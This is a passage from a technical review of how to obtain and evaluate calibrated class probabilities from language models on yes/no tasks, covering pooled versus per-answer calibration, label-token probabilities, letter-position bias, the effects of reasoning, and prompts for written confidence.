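This noise is the main argument for pooling. Panchenko and colleagues show that recalibration needs fewer examples when a problem with many classes is reduced to the single question of whether the top prediction was right. With two labels the saving is smaller because the data is split only in two, but for a rare class one of the two parts may be tiny. In the rare-class example, the 95% interval for the share of positives among 50 flagged cases runs from about 46% to 72%, which is enough to reject a share of 95%. With five flagged cases, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about eight points by chance.

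A single pooled number also makes models easier to compare, and it may be the only practical choice for open questions, which have no fixed labels to split by. It is enough for some decisions too. Anyone who accepts all 1,000 answers in the rare-class example will get 50 errors, as the confidence predicts. That total may be all they need if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, although it doesn't show that 20 of the errors were among the 50 flagged cases.

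So a pooled ECE is a reasonable summary if the accuracy and average confidence for each answer appear beside it. With two labels, this adds only four numbers.

### Measurements on language models

Few studies of language models report these numbers, and research on classification still relies mostly on the pooled measure. For example, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which is about classifiers built by putting labelled examples in a prompt, uses the pooled measure to define calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On a yes/no task, a nine-point gap like this could come equally from the "yes" and "no" answers or almost entirely from one of them.

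The study of wrist X-rays by Haupt and colleagues is an exception. Half of the 1,000 patients had a fracture.

| Model | Usual confidence | "Fracture" right | "No fracture" right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 for either answer | 56.5% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90 for "yes", 95 for "no" | 49.2% | 49.6% |

The comparison is approximate because the models gave their confidence for each image, whereas the accuracies are for patients. Confidence was 30 to 45 points too high for both "fracture" and "no fracture", so pooling the two answers would have hidden almost none of the error. In a clinic where fewer children have fractures, however, "fracture" would be right less often and "no fracture" more often.

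In *Safety-Flag*, a content moderation study, Hu (2026) asked models whether to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and reported ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. This shows that the model flags almost everything. However, splitting the items by their true label does not test top-label calibration, and even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly on such a split. If it flags items with 80% confidence and 80% of them are harmful, it is right on all of the harmful ones and wrong on all of the benign ones.

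Hu also gives each model's false-alarm rate F (the share of benign items flagged) and miss rate M (the share of harmful items not flagged). From these one can work out how often each answer is right. If a share π of all items is harmful, then

share of flags that are right = π(1 − M) / [π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F],

and the formula for "don't flag" is the same with F and M exchanged and π replaced by 1 − π. The table applies the formulas to Hu's balanced items and to a hypothetical platform where 5% of items are harmful, assuming that F and M stay the same.

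| Model | "Flag" right, 50% harmful | "Don't flag" right, 50% harmful | "Flag" right, 5% harmful | "Don't flag" right, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 66% | 5% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 63% | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 91% | 15% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 79% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 82% | 30% | 99% |

Even on balanced items, the two answers differ in reliability by 7 to 20 points, and the more reliable answer varies by model. If a model gave both answers the same confidence, that confidence would be miscalibrated for at least one of them. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest pooled ECE (0.127) of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

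The last two columns show the rare-class problem. At a 5% base rate, GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, would be right on about 90% of all items. If it reported 90% confidence with every answer, its confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated, yet only 30% of the items it flagged would be harmful. The constant 90% confidence is hypothetical, because Hu did not report how the model's confidence differed between the two answers.

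### Do models lean towards "yes"?

A general lean towards one answer would make cancellation more likely, and several studies have looked for one. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another, such as whether "she might attend the party" follows from "she will probably attend the party". They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" (a positive score) and fourteen towards "no". Among recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4 mini −0.34.

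Negative wordings such as "Does it not follow that…?" account for part of this. On positively phrased questions, which most classification prompts use, Opus 4.7 barely favored either answer. It was right on 89% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 87% of those whose correct answer was "no". Sonnet 4.6 was right on 99% and 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini on 67% and 89%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, a "yes" from Sonnet would be right 74% of the time and a "no" 99% of the time, compared with 86% and 73% for GPT-5.4 mini. Some of the difference may come from the inferences themselves, since the two kinds of question tested different ones.

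A prompt's wording can also change how often a model gives each answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify, first as a choice between two named options and then as a yes/no question. For English texts, the yes/no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. So the reliability of each answer may depend on how the prompt is worded.

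These studies counted answers without measuring confidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested class probabilities directly, on forecasting questions with known outcomes. On average, GPT-4o overstated the probability of "yes" by 11.8 percentage points, a Claude model by 7.1 and a Gemini model by 14.0. If the overstatement extends across the whole scale, the "yes" forecasts are overconfident and the "no" forecasts are underconfident. Pooling confidence across the two hides these opposite errors.

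The direction of the lean may depend on what "yes" means. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared probability judgements about good and bad outcomes, and found that 14 of 16 models favoured the good ones. The exceptions were Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which leaned the other way. An optimistic model might overstate the probability that a treatment works and understate the probability that a disease is present, even though "yes" is the positive class in both tasks. A correction fitted on one task could therefore make the probabilities on the other worse, which is a reason to use labelled examples from the task itself and to count the results separately for each answer.

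## Reading the class probability from the probabilities of the label tokens

A program with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the class probability from the probabilities of the two labels, without asking the model to write its confidence as a number and then converting that number.

### From two tokens to one probability

The prompt tells the model to answer with one of two labels, and the program reads the probability of each label at the position where the answer starts. In the earlier spam example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.05, "No" had 0.90, and other openings shared the remaining 0.05. Dividing by the total for the two labels gives

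s = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)] = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write the same formula in terms of the model's scores, with z₁ for the positive label and z₀ for the other:

s = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)] = σ(z₁ − z₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The scores of all other tokens cancel out. The difference z₁ − z₀ is the log odds of s, which is −2.89 here. If the model outputs the more likely label, its answer always agrees with s, so it cannot give a contradictory reply such as "no, 30%".

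The method is simplest when each label is a single token. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe, after checking that every model tested encodes each letter as one token. If a label spans several tokens, the program has to multiply their probabilities, which tends to penalize the longer label. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring only the positions where the possible labels diverge. In that paper's tests, shortening every label to one token often made classification worse, although the scores still separated the classes.

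A label can also be written in several ways. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. They then check the labels' total probability. If the total is above about 0.75, they consider it meaningful to ask how the model divides probability between the labels. If it is 0.30, they consider it unclear whether the model is treating the labels as the possible answers.

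Normalizing hides this problem because the two results always sum to 1. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "No", 0.02 to "Yes" and 0.40 to "Possibly". The formula returns s = 0.06, a confident "no", although the most likely reply was "Possibly". If "Possibly" counted as a "yes", s would be 0.58. *The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this kind of normalization as a significant cause of overconfidence. Storing the total label probability beside s therefore makes sense, as does changing the prompt if the total is often low.

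### Reading only the chosen label

Some programs read only the probability P of the label the model chose and assign 1 − P to the other label. Bigan and Dufour (2026) did this in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, where they used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to predict outcomes such as whether a sepsis patient would survive.

This shortcut gives the other label all the probability that belongs to neither label. In the spam example, s becomes 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, nearly twice the normalized value. The shortcut can also reverse the answer. If "No" has 0.45, "Yes" has 0.25 and other tokens share 0.30, the model answers "no", but the shortcut gives s = 0.55, while normalizing gives 0.36. The two methods agree closely when the labels hold nearly all the probability. Every reply that Bigan and Dufour received was one of the two permitted outcomes, so the difference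 was probably small in their study.

A program may also fail to find the other label, because services that return token probabilities usually list only the few most likely tokens. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models label texts 1 or 0 according to whether they involved moral themes such as fairness, and requested the 20 most likely tokens. If the other label was not on the list, they gave the chosen label a probability of 1. Under their formula, s then equals the model's answer, 1 or 0.

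Their worked example gets this wrong. The model answers 0 for fairness and the label 1 is missing from the list, so the formula gives a probability of 0 that the text involves fairness. The example gives a final probability of 1.0 because it treats confidence in the answer as the class probability, even though no one asked the model for a written confidence.

A label missing from the list could have any probability up to that of the last token listed, so the list doesn't justify setting s to exactly 0 or 1. If the model chose "No" with probability 0.999 and the twentieth and last token has probability 0.000001, s lies between 0 and about 0.000001. The choice of s within this range hardly affects the Brier score, but log loss is infinite if s = 0 and the case is positive. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* avoids infinite losses by never letting a probability fall below 10⁻¹². One such mistake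 still produces a log loss of 27.6, about 40 times the loss from a prediction of 50%.

### Bias towards a letter or position

A common method is to label the options "A" and "B" in the prompt and read the model's probabilities for those letters. But models often favour one letter or position regardless of the content. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options and Llama 3.1 8B the second, even when the prompt gave the odds of each option.

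Suppose the evidence alone gives the positive class log odds of d, and the model's bias toward "A" adds b to the log odds of whichever class has that letter. The positive class then has log odds of d + b when it is labeled "A" and d − b when it is labeled "B". With d = −1 and b = 2, s is 0.73 for a case when the positive class is "A" and 0.05 for the same case when it is "B". Without the bias, s would be 0.27.

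One remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, averaged the two probabilities, which gives 0.39 in this example. If the bias is a constant added to the log odds, averaging the log odds instead would cancel it exactly and recover 0.27. Both methods need two model calls per estimate.

Another remedy is to assign the letters at random. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) does this for a fake-news detector, keeping the same assignment for an article and all its rewritten versions. Randomizing stops a preference for "A" from looking like a preference for "real" or "fake" across the dataset. But each article's score is still biased, in a direction that varies by article.

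When each case gets only one call, a fixed order may rank the cases better than a random one. With a fixed order, a constant bias shifts every case's log odds by the same amount. This leaves the ranking unchanged, and recalibration on labelled examples can remove the shift. Assigning the letters at random would rank some cases too high and others too low.

### The probability of "True"

P(True) is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt presents a statement and asks whether it is true or false, usually normalized over the tokens "True" and "False". If the statement is "This email is spam", P(True) is the class probability, s. If the statement is "The proposed answer, 'not spam', is correct", P(True) is the answer confidence, c, and must be converted to s. A P(True) of 0.95 would mean a 95% chance of spam in the first case and a 5% chance in the second.

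*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used P(True) in the second sense, with a model first proposing an answer and then judging it. A classification task with fixed labels can skip the proposal step by asking about the positive class directly. Plaud and colleagues apply the same idea to multiple-choice questions by turning each four-option question into four true-or-false questions. The four probabilities need not sum to 1, and the earlier test of Qwen3.8-27B showed that the same is true of the probabilities of a statement and its negation.

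### Token scores and written probabilities on census data

Cruz and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison of token scores with written class probabilities. They tested whether models could predict if a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts such as age, occupation and education, using a test set of 160,000 people from the 2018 American Community Survey. The 17 models were GPT-4o mini and the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and Gemma families.

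Income suits this purpose because ten facts do not determine it, so even the best possible predictor would often have to give a probability well away from 0 and 1. On a quiz question with one right answer, by contrast, a model that knows the answer should be nearly certain.

Each model received two prompts. The first offered "below $50,000" and "above $50,000" as options A and B. Cruz and colleagues normalized the probabilities of the two letters and averaged the results over both orders of the options. The second prompt asked for the probability that the person earned above $50,000 and supplied "0." as the start of the answer. The program then took the most likely digit at each of the next two steps, without weighting the alternatives by their probabilities. Both prompts produced a class probability, so the ECE and AUC below evaluate predictions of whether a person was a high or low earner.

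| Model | ECE, token | ECE, written | Brier, token | Brier, written | AUC, token | AUC, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
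| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2B, tuned | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Written probabilities had a lower ECE in eight of the nine instruction-tuned models, all except Yi 34B. They ranked people slightly worse in eight of the nine and equally well in the other. Among base models, written probabilities lowered ECE in five and raised it in three. On four other census tasks, they again mostly improved the calibration of tuned models. The best-calibrated model varied by task, so a good result on income would not have shown which model to use for another question.

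About 37% of the people earned above $50,000. GPT-4o mini's token scores ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.85, but were so extreme that, used as probabilities, they had a Brier score of 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from giving everyone a 37% probability. A logistic regression trained on 1.5 million other people ranked people less well, with an AUC of 0.79, but was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03.

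Base models were underconfident, while tuned models were overconfident. Token scores from base models clustered around 0.5, and those from tuned models were often near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had almost the same accuracy, at 70% and 69%, but average confidence was about 63% for the base version and 91% for the tuned one.

Cruz and colleagues also varied the number of facts they gave Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only place of birth and race. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, as they should be. But the tuned version's scores were much more spread out however many facts it was given, even when those facts gave little information about income.

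Calibration also differed between groups in some models. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people. Most other models had no gap that large, and some base models gave Black people higher scores than Asian people.

### Why instruction tuning makes token scores extreme

A token probability is the chance that the model writes a label, which can differ from the chance that the label is true. Training with rewards pushes probability towards the preferred answer, and the shift can be large.

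Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile earn above $50,000. If training gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, a model that writes "above" with probability p earns on average

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

Suppose "above" is the correct label in 60% of cases like this one, and the model answers "above" with probability p. If training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong answer with 0, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The penalty used to train base models, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct label, is lowest on average at p = 0.6. Developers often add to the reward training a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. The best log odds are then the starting log odds plus the difference in average reward between the two labels divided by β. Here the difference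 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so with β = 0.05 the log odds rise by 4 and the probability of "above" moves from 0.60 to 0.99.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Lovering and colleagues cite evidence that training on example responses, without any rewards, can also concentrate probability too much. In their own tests, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% for the colour of a marble drawn from a bag described as holding 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones.

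Newer models do not all behave this way. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about events with known odds, such as rolling a die. Every answer was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds. By contrast, in *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B was spread across the whole range from 0.5 to 1 when they predicted, without reasoning, which intensive-care patients would die in hospital.

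*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the opposite of the census result. It tested whether Gemma 4 E4B, a small instruction-tuned model, can tell from the names of two variables whether one directly causes the other. On three datasets, the ECE was between 0.01 and 0.03 for token scores and between 0.35 and 0.55 for written scores. The token scores ranked the pairs only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.69, so some of their good calibration may come from staying close to the base rate.

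None of these tests covers the largest commercial models of late 2026. The results for smaller and older models vary too much to assume that one kind of number will be better calibrated than the other.

### Which number ranks patients better?

The evidence leans towards token probabilities for ranking cases. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Gu and colleagues of six open models on five medical datasets. Written probabilities separated patients with the outcome from those without it less well than token probabilities did, and the gap was larger for small models and for rare outcomes. Token probabilities also ranked cases better in the census results, though the differences were mostly a few hundredths of AUC. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, which includes newer models such as Qwen 3.5 9B, found that confidence written on a verbal scale was the best calibrated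 but significantly worse at telling cases apart.

When a model writes out its probabilities, many patients get the same value. In Jang and colleagues' data, gpt-oss-120b wrote only 55 different values for 3,228 patients, while the scores computed from its token probabilities took 1,375 different values.

The AUCs in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* also favour token probabilities, but they measure how well the probabilities separate right from wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They are better evidence for using token probabilities to decide which answers to check than for using them to rank patients by risk.

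The main contrary result comes from *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Token scores and written probabilities were both no better than chance at separating patients with and without each condition, with average AUCs of 0.499 and 0.509 respectively.

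The token scores in that study all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. Such a narrow range is odd for instruction-tuned models, which usually give extreme scores. It might reflect how the program read the scores, but that would not explain why the written probabilities also failed. The models did represent something useful about the patients, because a conventional classifier trained on their internal activity did much better. For sepsis, it nearly matched a classifier trained on the original data.

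Bigan and Dufour had better results when they put examples in the prompt. With ten example patients whose outcomes were known, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94 on three datasets. The raw token scores still clustered near 0 and 1, so the Brier scores were poor until the token scores were recalibrated.

### Tokens read after written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probabilities of the label tokens then depend on the reasoning as well as on the case. If the reasoning ends "therefore this patient is likely to die", the label that follows will almost certainly match, even if the case was unclear at the start.

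With x for the case and r for a line of reasoning, the probability over all the reasoning the model might have written is

P(y = 1 | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y = 1 | x, r).

A single call gives P(y = 1 | x, r) for one r only. Sampling K lines of reasoning and averaging gives an estimate of the whole sum:

s ≈ (1/K) Σₖ P(y = 1 | x, rₖ).

Suppose seven out of ten samples end with s = 0.001 and three with s = 0.999. The average is 0.30, but any single sample would give a probability near 0 or 1. Averaging therefore captures how much the model's conclusions vary between samples. The average may still be miscalibrated, because all ten lines of reasoning may share the same mistake.

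Jang and colleagues measured the effect on the intensive-care patients. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's confidence was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients. About 72% of its explanations, and 44% of those from Qwen3-14B, contained a verdict just before the answer. The explanations tended to include evidence for only one outcome. When the researchers asked for evidence on both sides, the ECE of an average over ten samples fell from 0.236 to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3-14B.

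Gemma 4 E4B's token scores collapsed in the same way. After step-by-step reasoning, their AUC was 0.50 on all three datasets, and their ECE rose above 0.55. The calibration of written probabilities improved greatly, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.09, but their AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.88.

For a single call with reasoning, a written probability is therefore usually the better choice. Jang and colleagues used one to test reasoning models because averaging answers did better only at about 30 samples per patient. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning usually express confidence less reliably in words than through token probabilities. That finding is about confidence in an answer and may not apply to class probabilities.

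Training can also help the token score take intermediate values instead of clustering near 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to write the evidence for each outcome separately, then give the label without first stating a conclusion. Its average ECE on five hospital datasets was 0.038. The training used patients' true outcomes, so the format alone does not account for the result, and prompting a model to use the same format may not work as well.

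### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities. For models offered through a commercial service, access depends on the company and the model. Bigan and Dufour obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o from OpenAI in January 2026. They were not available for Claude and Gemini models in May 2024, when the models for the study of medical exam questions were chosen, or for most of the models in Sun and colleagues' 2026 tests.

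These reports do not provide a current list for late 2026, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model and checking the reply. DeepSeek's service accepted Chen and colleagues' requests but returned a log probability of −9999 for every candidate token, which made every score 0 or 1. Toney and Wails later analysed token probabilities from DeepSeek-Chat, so the service may since have changed.

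Some services hide the probabilities but let the user add a constant to a token's score, a setting that OpenAI calls "logit bias". Plaud and colleagues show how to use this setting to test whether s reaches a threshold t. Adding −log(t/(1 − t)) to the score of the positive label makes the model choose that label exactly when s ≥ t. For example, a spam filter that deletes email when s ≥ 0.95 would add −2.94 and need only one call per email, without computing s. This works if the model always picks the more likely token and answers only with one of the two labels.

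Finding s itself takes several calls with different thresholds, each of which can halve the remaining range. Evaluating a model takes only one call per labelled case. Plaud and colleagues draw a random threshold T between 0 and 1 for each case and record a loss of 2(1 − T) if a positive case falls below it, 2T if a negative case reaches it, and 0 otherwise. For a positive case, the average loss over all thresholds is

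∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²,

which is its squared error. For a negative case, the average is s². The mean loss over many cases therefore estimates the Brier score without revealing a single probability. The random thresholds add some noise, with a variance of at most 1/(3N) for N cases.

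## Asking for the number in words, before or after an answer is chosen

When a service hides its token probabilities, or when reasoning has pushed them all close to 0 or 1, a program has to read the model's confidence from a number in its text. The wording of the prompt determines which number the model writes and whether it chooses an answer first.

### Four prompts

| Prompt | Sample wording | Example reply | What comes out | Conversion |
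|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability alone | "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this email is spam? Reply with the number only." | 5% | s | none |
| Label, then confidence | "Is this email spam? Answer yes or no, then give the probability that your answer is correct." | no, 95% | ŷ and c | needed |
| A probability for each label | "Give the probability that this email is spam and the probability that it is legitimate. They must add up to 100%." | spam 5%, legitimate 95% | s and 1 − s | none |
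| Confidence in a second turn | After a "yes" or "no": "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that your answer is correct?" | 95% | c, for the earlier ŷ | needed |

The first prompt returns no label, so the program has to apply its own threshold to get one. Cruz and colleagues used this kind of prompt to get written probabilities of a high income. Such a prompt can use the word "confidence" and still return a class probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked models for their confidence that a statement was correct, with 0% meaning definitely invalid and 100% definitely valid. The models had not chosen an answer, so the number was the probability that the statement was correct. Defining 0% and 100% in the prompt is an easy way to prevent confusion.

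With the second prompt, the model writes the number after the label, so the number can depend on it. A prompt could instead request the probability of spam before the label. The number then couldn't depend on a written label, although the model might already lean towards one.

The third prompt also works for three or more labels, where conversion fails. If the numbers don't add up to 100%, the program can divide each by their total. There is some evidence that asking for a probability for every alternative helps. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues in which models did this for every candidate answer. It lowered the Brier score and ECE on several datasets with a closed set of answers, especially for smaller models, but made both worse for one model on a set of olympiad problems.

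The fourth prompt takes two calls, so it does not give a single-shot estimate, but it lets a program add a confidence to an answer it already has. If the second question asks for the probability of spam instead, the reply is s and needs no conversion.

### An event with a 30% chance

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a patient will return within a month, and 30% of similar patients do. The right class probability for "yes" is 0.30. The better answer is "no", and the right confidence in it is 0.70, which converts to a probability of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 for "yes".

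A model might instead write "no, 95%", where 95% is its confidence that a return is less likely than not. That confidence is not too high, since "no" is the better answer when the chance of a return is 30%. But the conversion rule treats 95% as the chance that the patient stays away, and gives s = 0.05. For patients like this one, the average squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.27.

Labelled examples could correct this if the model answered "no, 95%" only when a patient's risk was 30%. But the model may be just as sure of its analysis for a patient whose risk is 5%, and it would then give the same answer for both.

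Freedman and Toni similarly distinguish uncertainty about whether a model's output is right from uncertainty about the state of the world. A request for confidence in an answer can refer to either, at least when the outcome is partly a matter of chance. "The probability that the patient returns within a month" has one natural reading, which is a good reason to prefer the first prompt for forecasts and risks. Someone who needs the second prompt could try asking in how many of 100 similar cases the answer would be right.

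A model may give an extreme number even when the question is clear. Jhang gave models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a GPT-6.1 model, a short scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was before and after a new piece of information. One prompt asked for a single probability, and another for five candidate probabilities with weights, which Jhang averaged. In all 15 configurations tested, the weighted average was at the ends of the scale less often than the single probability, by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also tended to move less after the new information, by up to 14 points. The data recorded only which way each probability should move, so they can't be used to judge which prompt gave more accurate probabilities.

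### Does choosing an answer raise confidence in it?

In 1987, the psychologists Ronis and Yates compared the probability judgments people make with and without choosing an answer first. People remember what they chose, which makes the effect of choosing hard to isolate, but a program can leave a language model's earlier answer out of the next prompt.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was a given city's, then asked it for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts added advice attributed to another model, whose accuracy was stated. They measured confidence as the rescaled token probability of the option the model first chose, so these results are not about confidence written as a number.

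Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21. Without advice, confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible. The increase was unjustified because the model had received no new evidence about the city.

The model might have been copying the answer it saw. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer, when that was shown, only 8.8% of the time. So its response still depended on the question, at least when the question was easy. On harder questions, copying could still explain part of the effect.

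When the first answer was hidden, advice against it moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy warranted. A challenge in the second turn, such as "Are you sure?", could lower confidence in a similar way, so a neutral question is safer.

#### The same answer from the model or from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did measure written confidence. Besides comparing base and tuned models, they tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. For each MMLU question, they placed each of the four options, one at a time, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They used the same six open models and measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as P(True).

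| Confidence measure | Average increase, six open models | Range across the six | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.070 to 0.312 | 0.076 |
| Written percentage | 0.181 | 0.015 to 0.354 | 0.112 |
| Verbal scale | 0.268 | 0.025 to 0.461 | 0.222 |

The numbers are the increase in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own. Confidence rose for every model on every measure, though the written percentage for Llama 3.1 70B rose by less than two points. The written percentage also rose on average for arithmetic problems (0.101), questions about common misconceptions (0.080) and MMLU questions without listed options (0.165). Models often defer to users, which would have produced the opposite result.

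This experiment tests the effect of an answer appearing to be the model's own more than the effect of choosing it. The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models had not chosen most of the answers they seemed to have given. One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", which could account for some of the difference in results.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This lowered ECE by an average of 0.179 for written percentages. However, anything that lowers confidence would tend to score well on their test. They asked about all four options for each question, and only one was correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when answers were shown as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they were shown as the user's.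 In a spam filter, the model gives its confidence only in the answer it chose, which may be right 95% of the time. If that confidence is already about right, lowering it would make it less accurate.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* suggests that an answer's content matters as well as its apparent author. It inserted answers into the model's reply without saying where they came from, and let the model write only the probability. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Spelling had a larger effect than either, as models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than an accepted alternative form.

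#### What inflated confidence does to the class probability

Suppose committing to an answer adds a fixed amount a to every confidence. After conversion, s rises by a when the answer is "yes" and falls by a when it is "no". For example, if the confidence in a "no" should be 0.70 but is stated as 0.91, a 30% risk is reported as 9%. Calibration gets worse for both answers, but the order of the cases stays the same, because all the "yes" cases move up and all the "no" cases move down by the same amount. Labelled examples could then correct the shift.

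Ranking gets worse if the increase varies from case to case, or if many confidences reach 100% and tie. The models in these experiments differed widely in how much their confidence rose, so subtracting a standard amount is unwise.

#### Readiness to stand by an answer

Written confidence may partly measure a model's commitment to its answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models did not know about this step when they rated their confidence.

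For the four models tested without reasoning, the written number was usually a better predictor of whether the model later gave its answer than of whether that answer was correct. When the number was on a 0–100 scale, its AUC was up to 0.25 higher for separating given answers from withheld ones than for separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well in most of the tests.

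A model that withheld answers below some level of written confidence could produce the same pattern, even if that confidence measured only the chance of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of written confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. This makes the "no, 95%" in the hospital example easier to understand, because a model could be quite ready to stand by "no" when the chance of a return is 30%. It doesn't show that committing to an answer raises confidence, since the rating came before the decision.

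#### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the first two prompts. A direct test would take the same yes/no cases, ask one copy of the model for the class probability and another for a label with confidence, convert the second reply to a class probability, and score both against the true labels. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test on language models. The evidence that a visible answer raises confidence gives some reason to expect more extreme values from the second prompt, but that evidence comes from experiments with second turns and inserted answers. A few hundred labelled cases would be enough to compare the two prompts for a particular model and task.

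### Do the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one?

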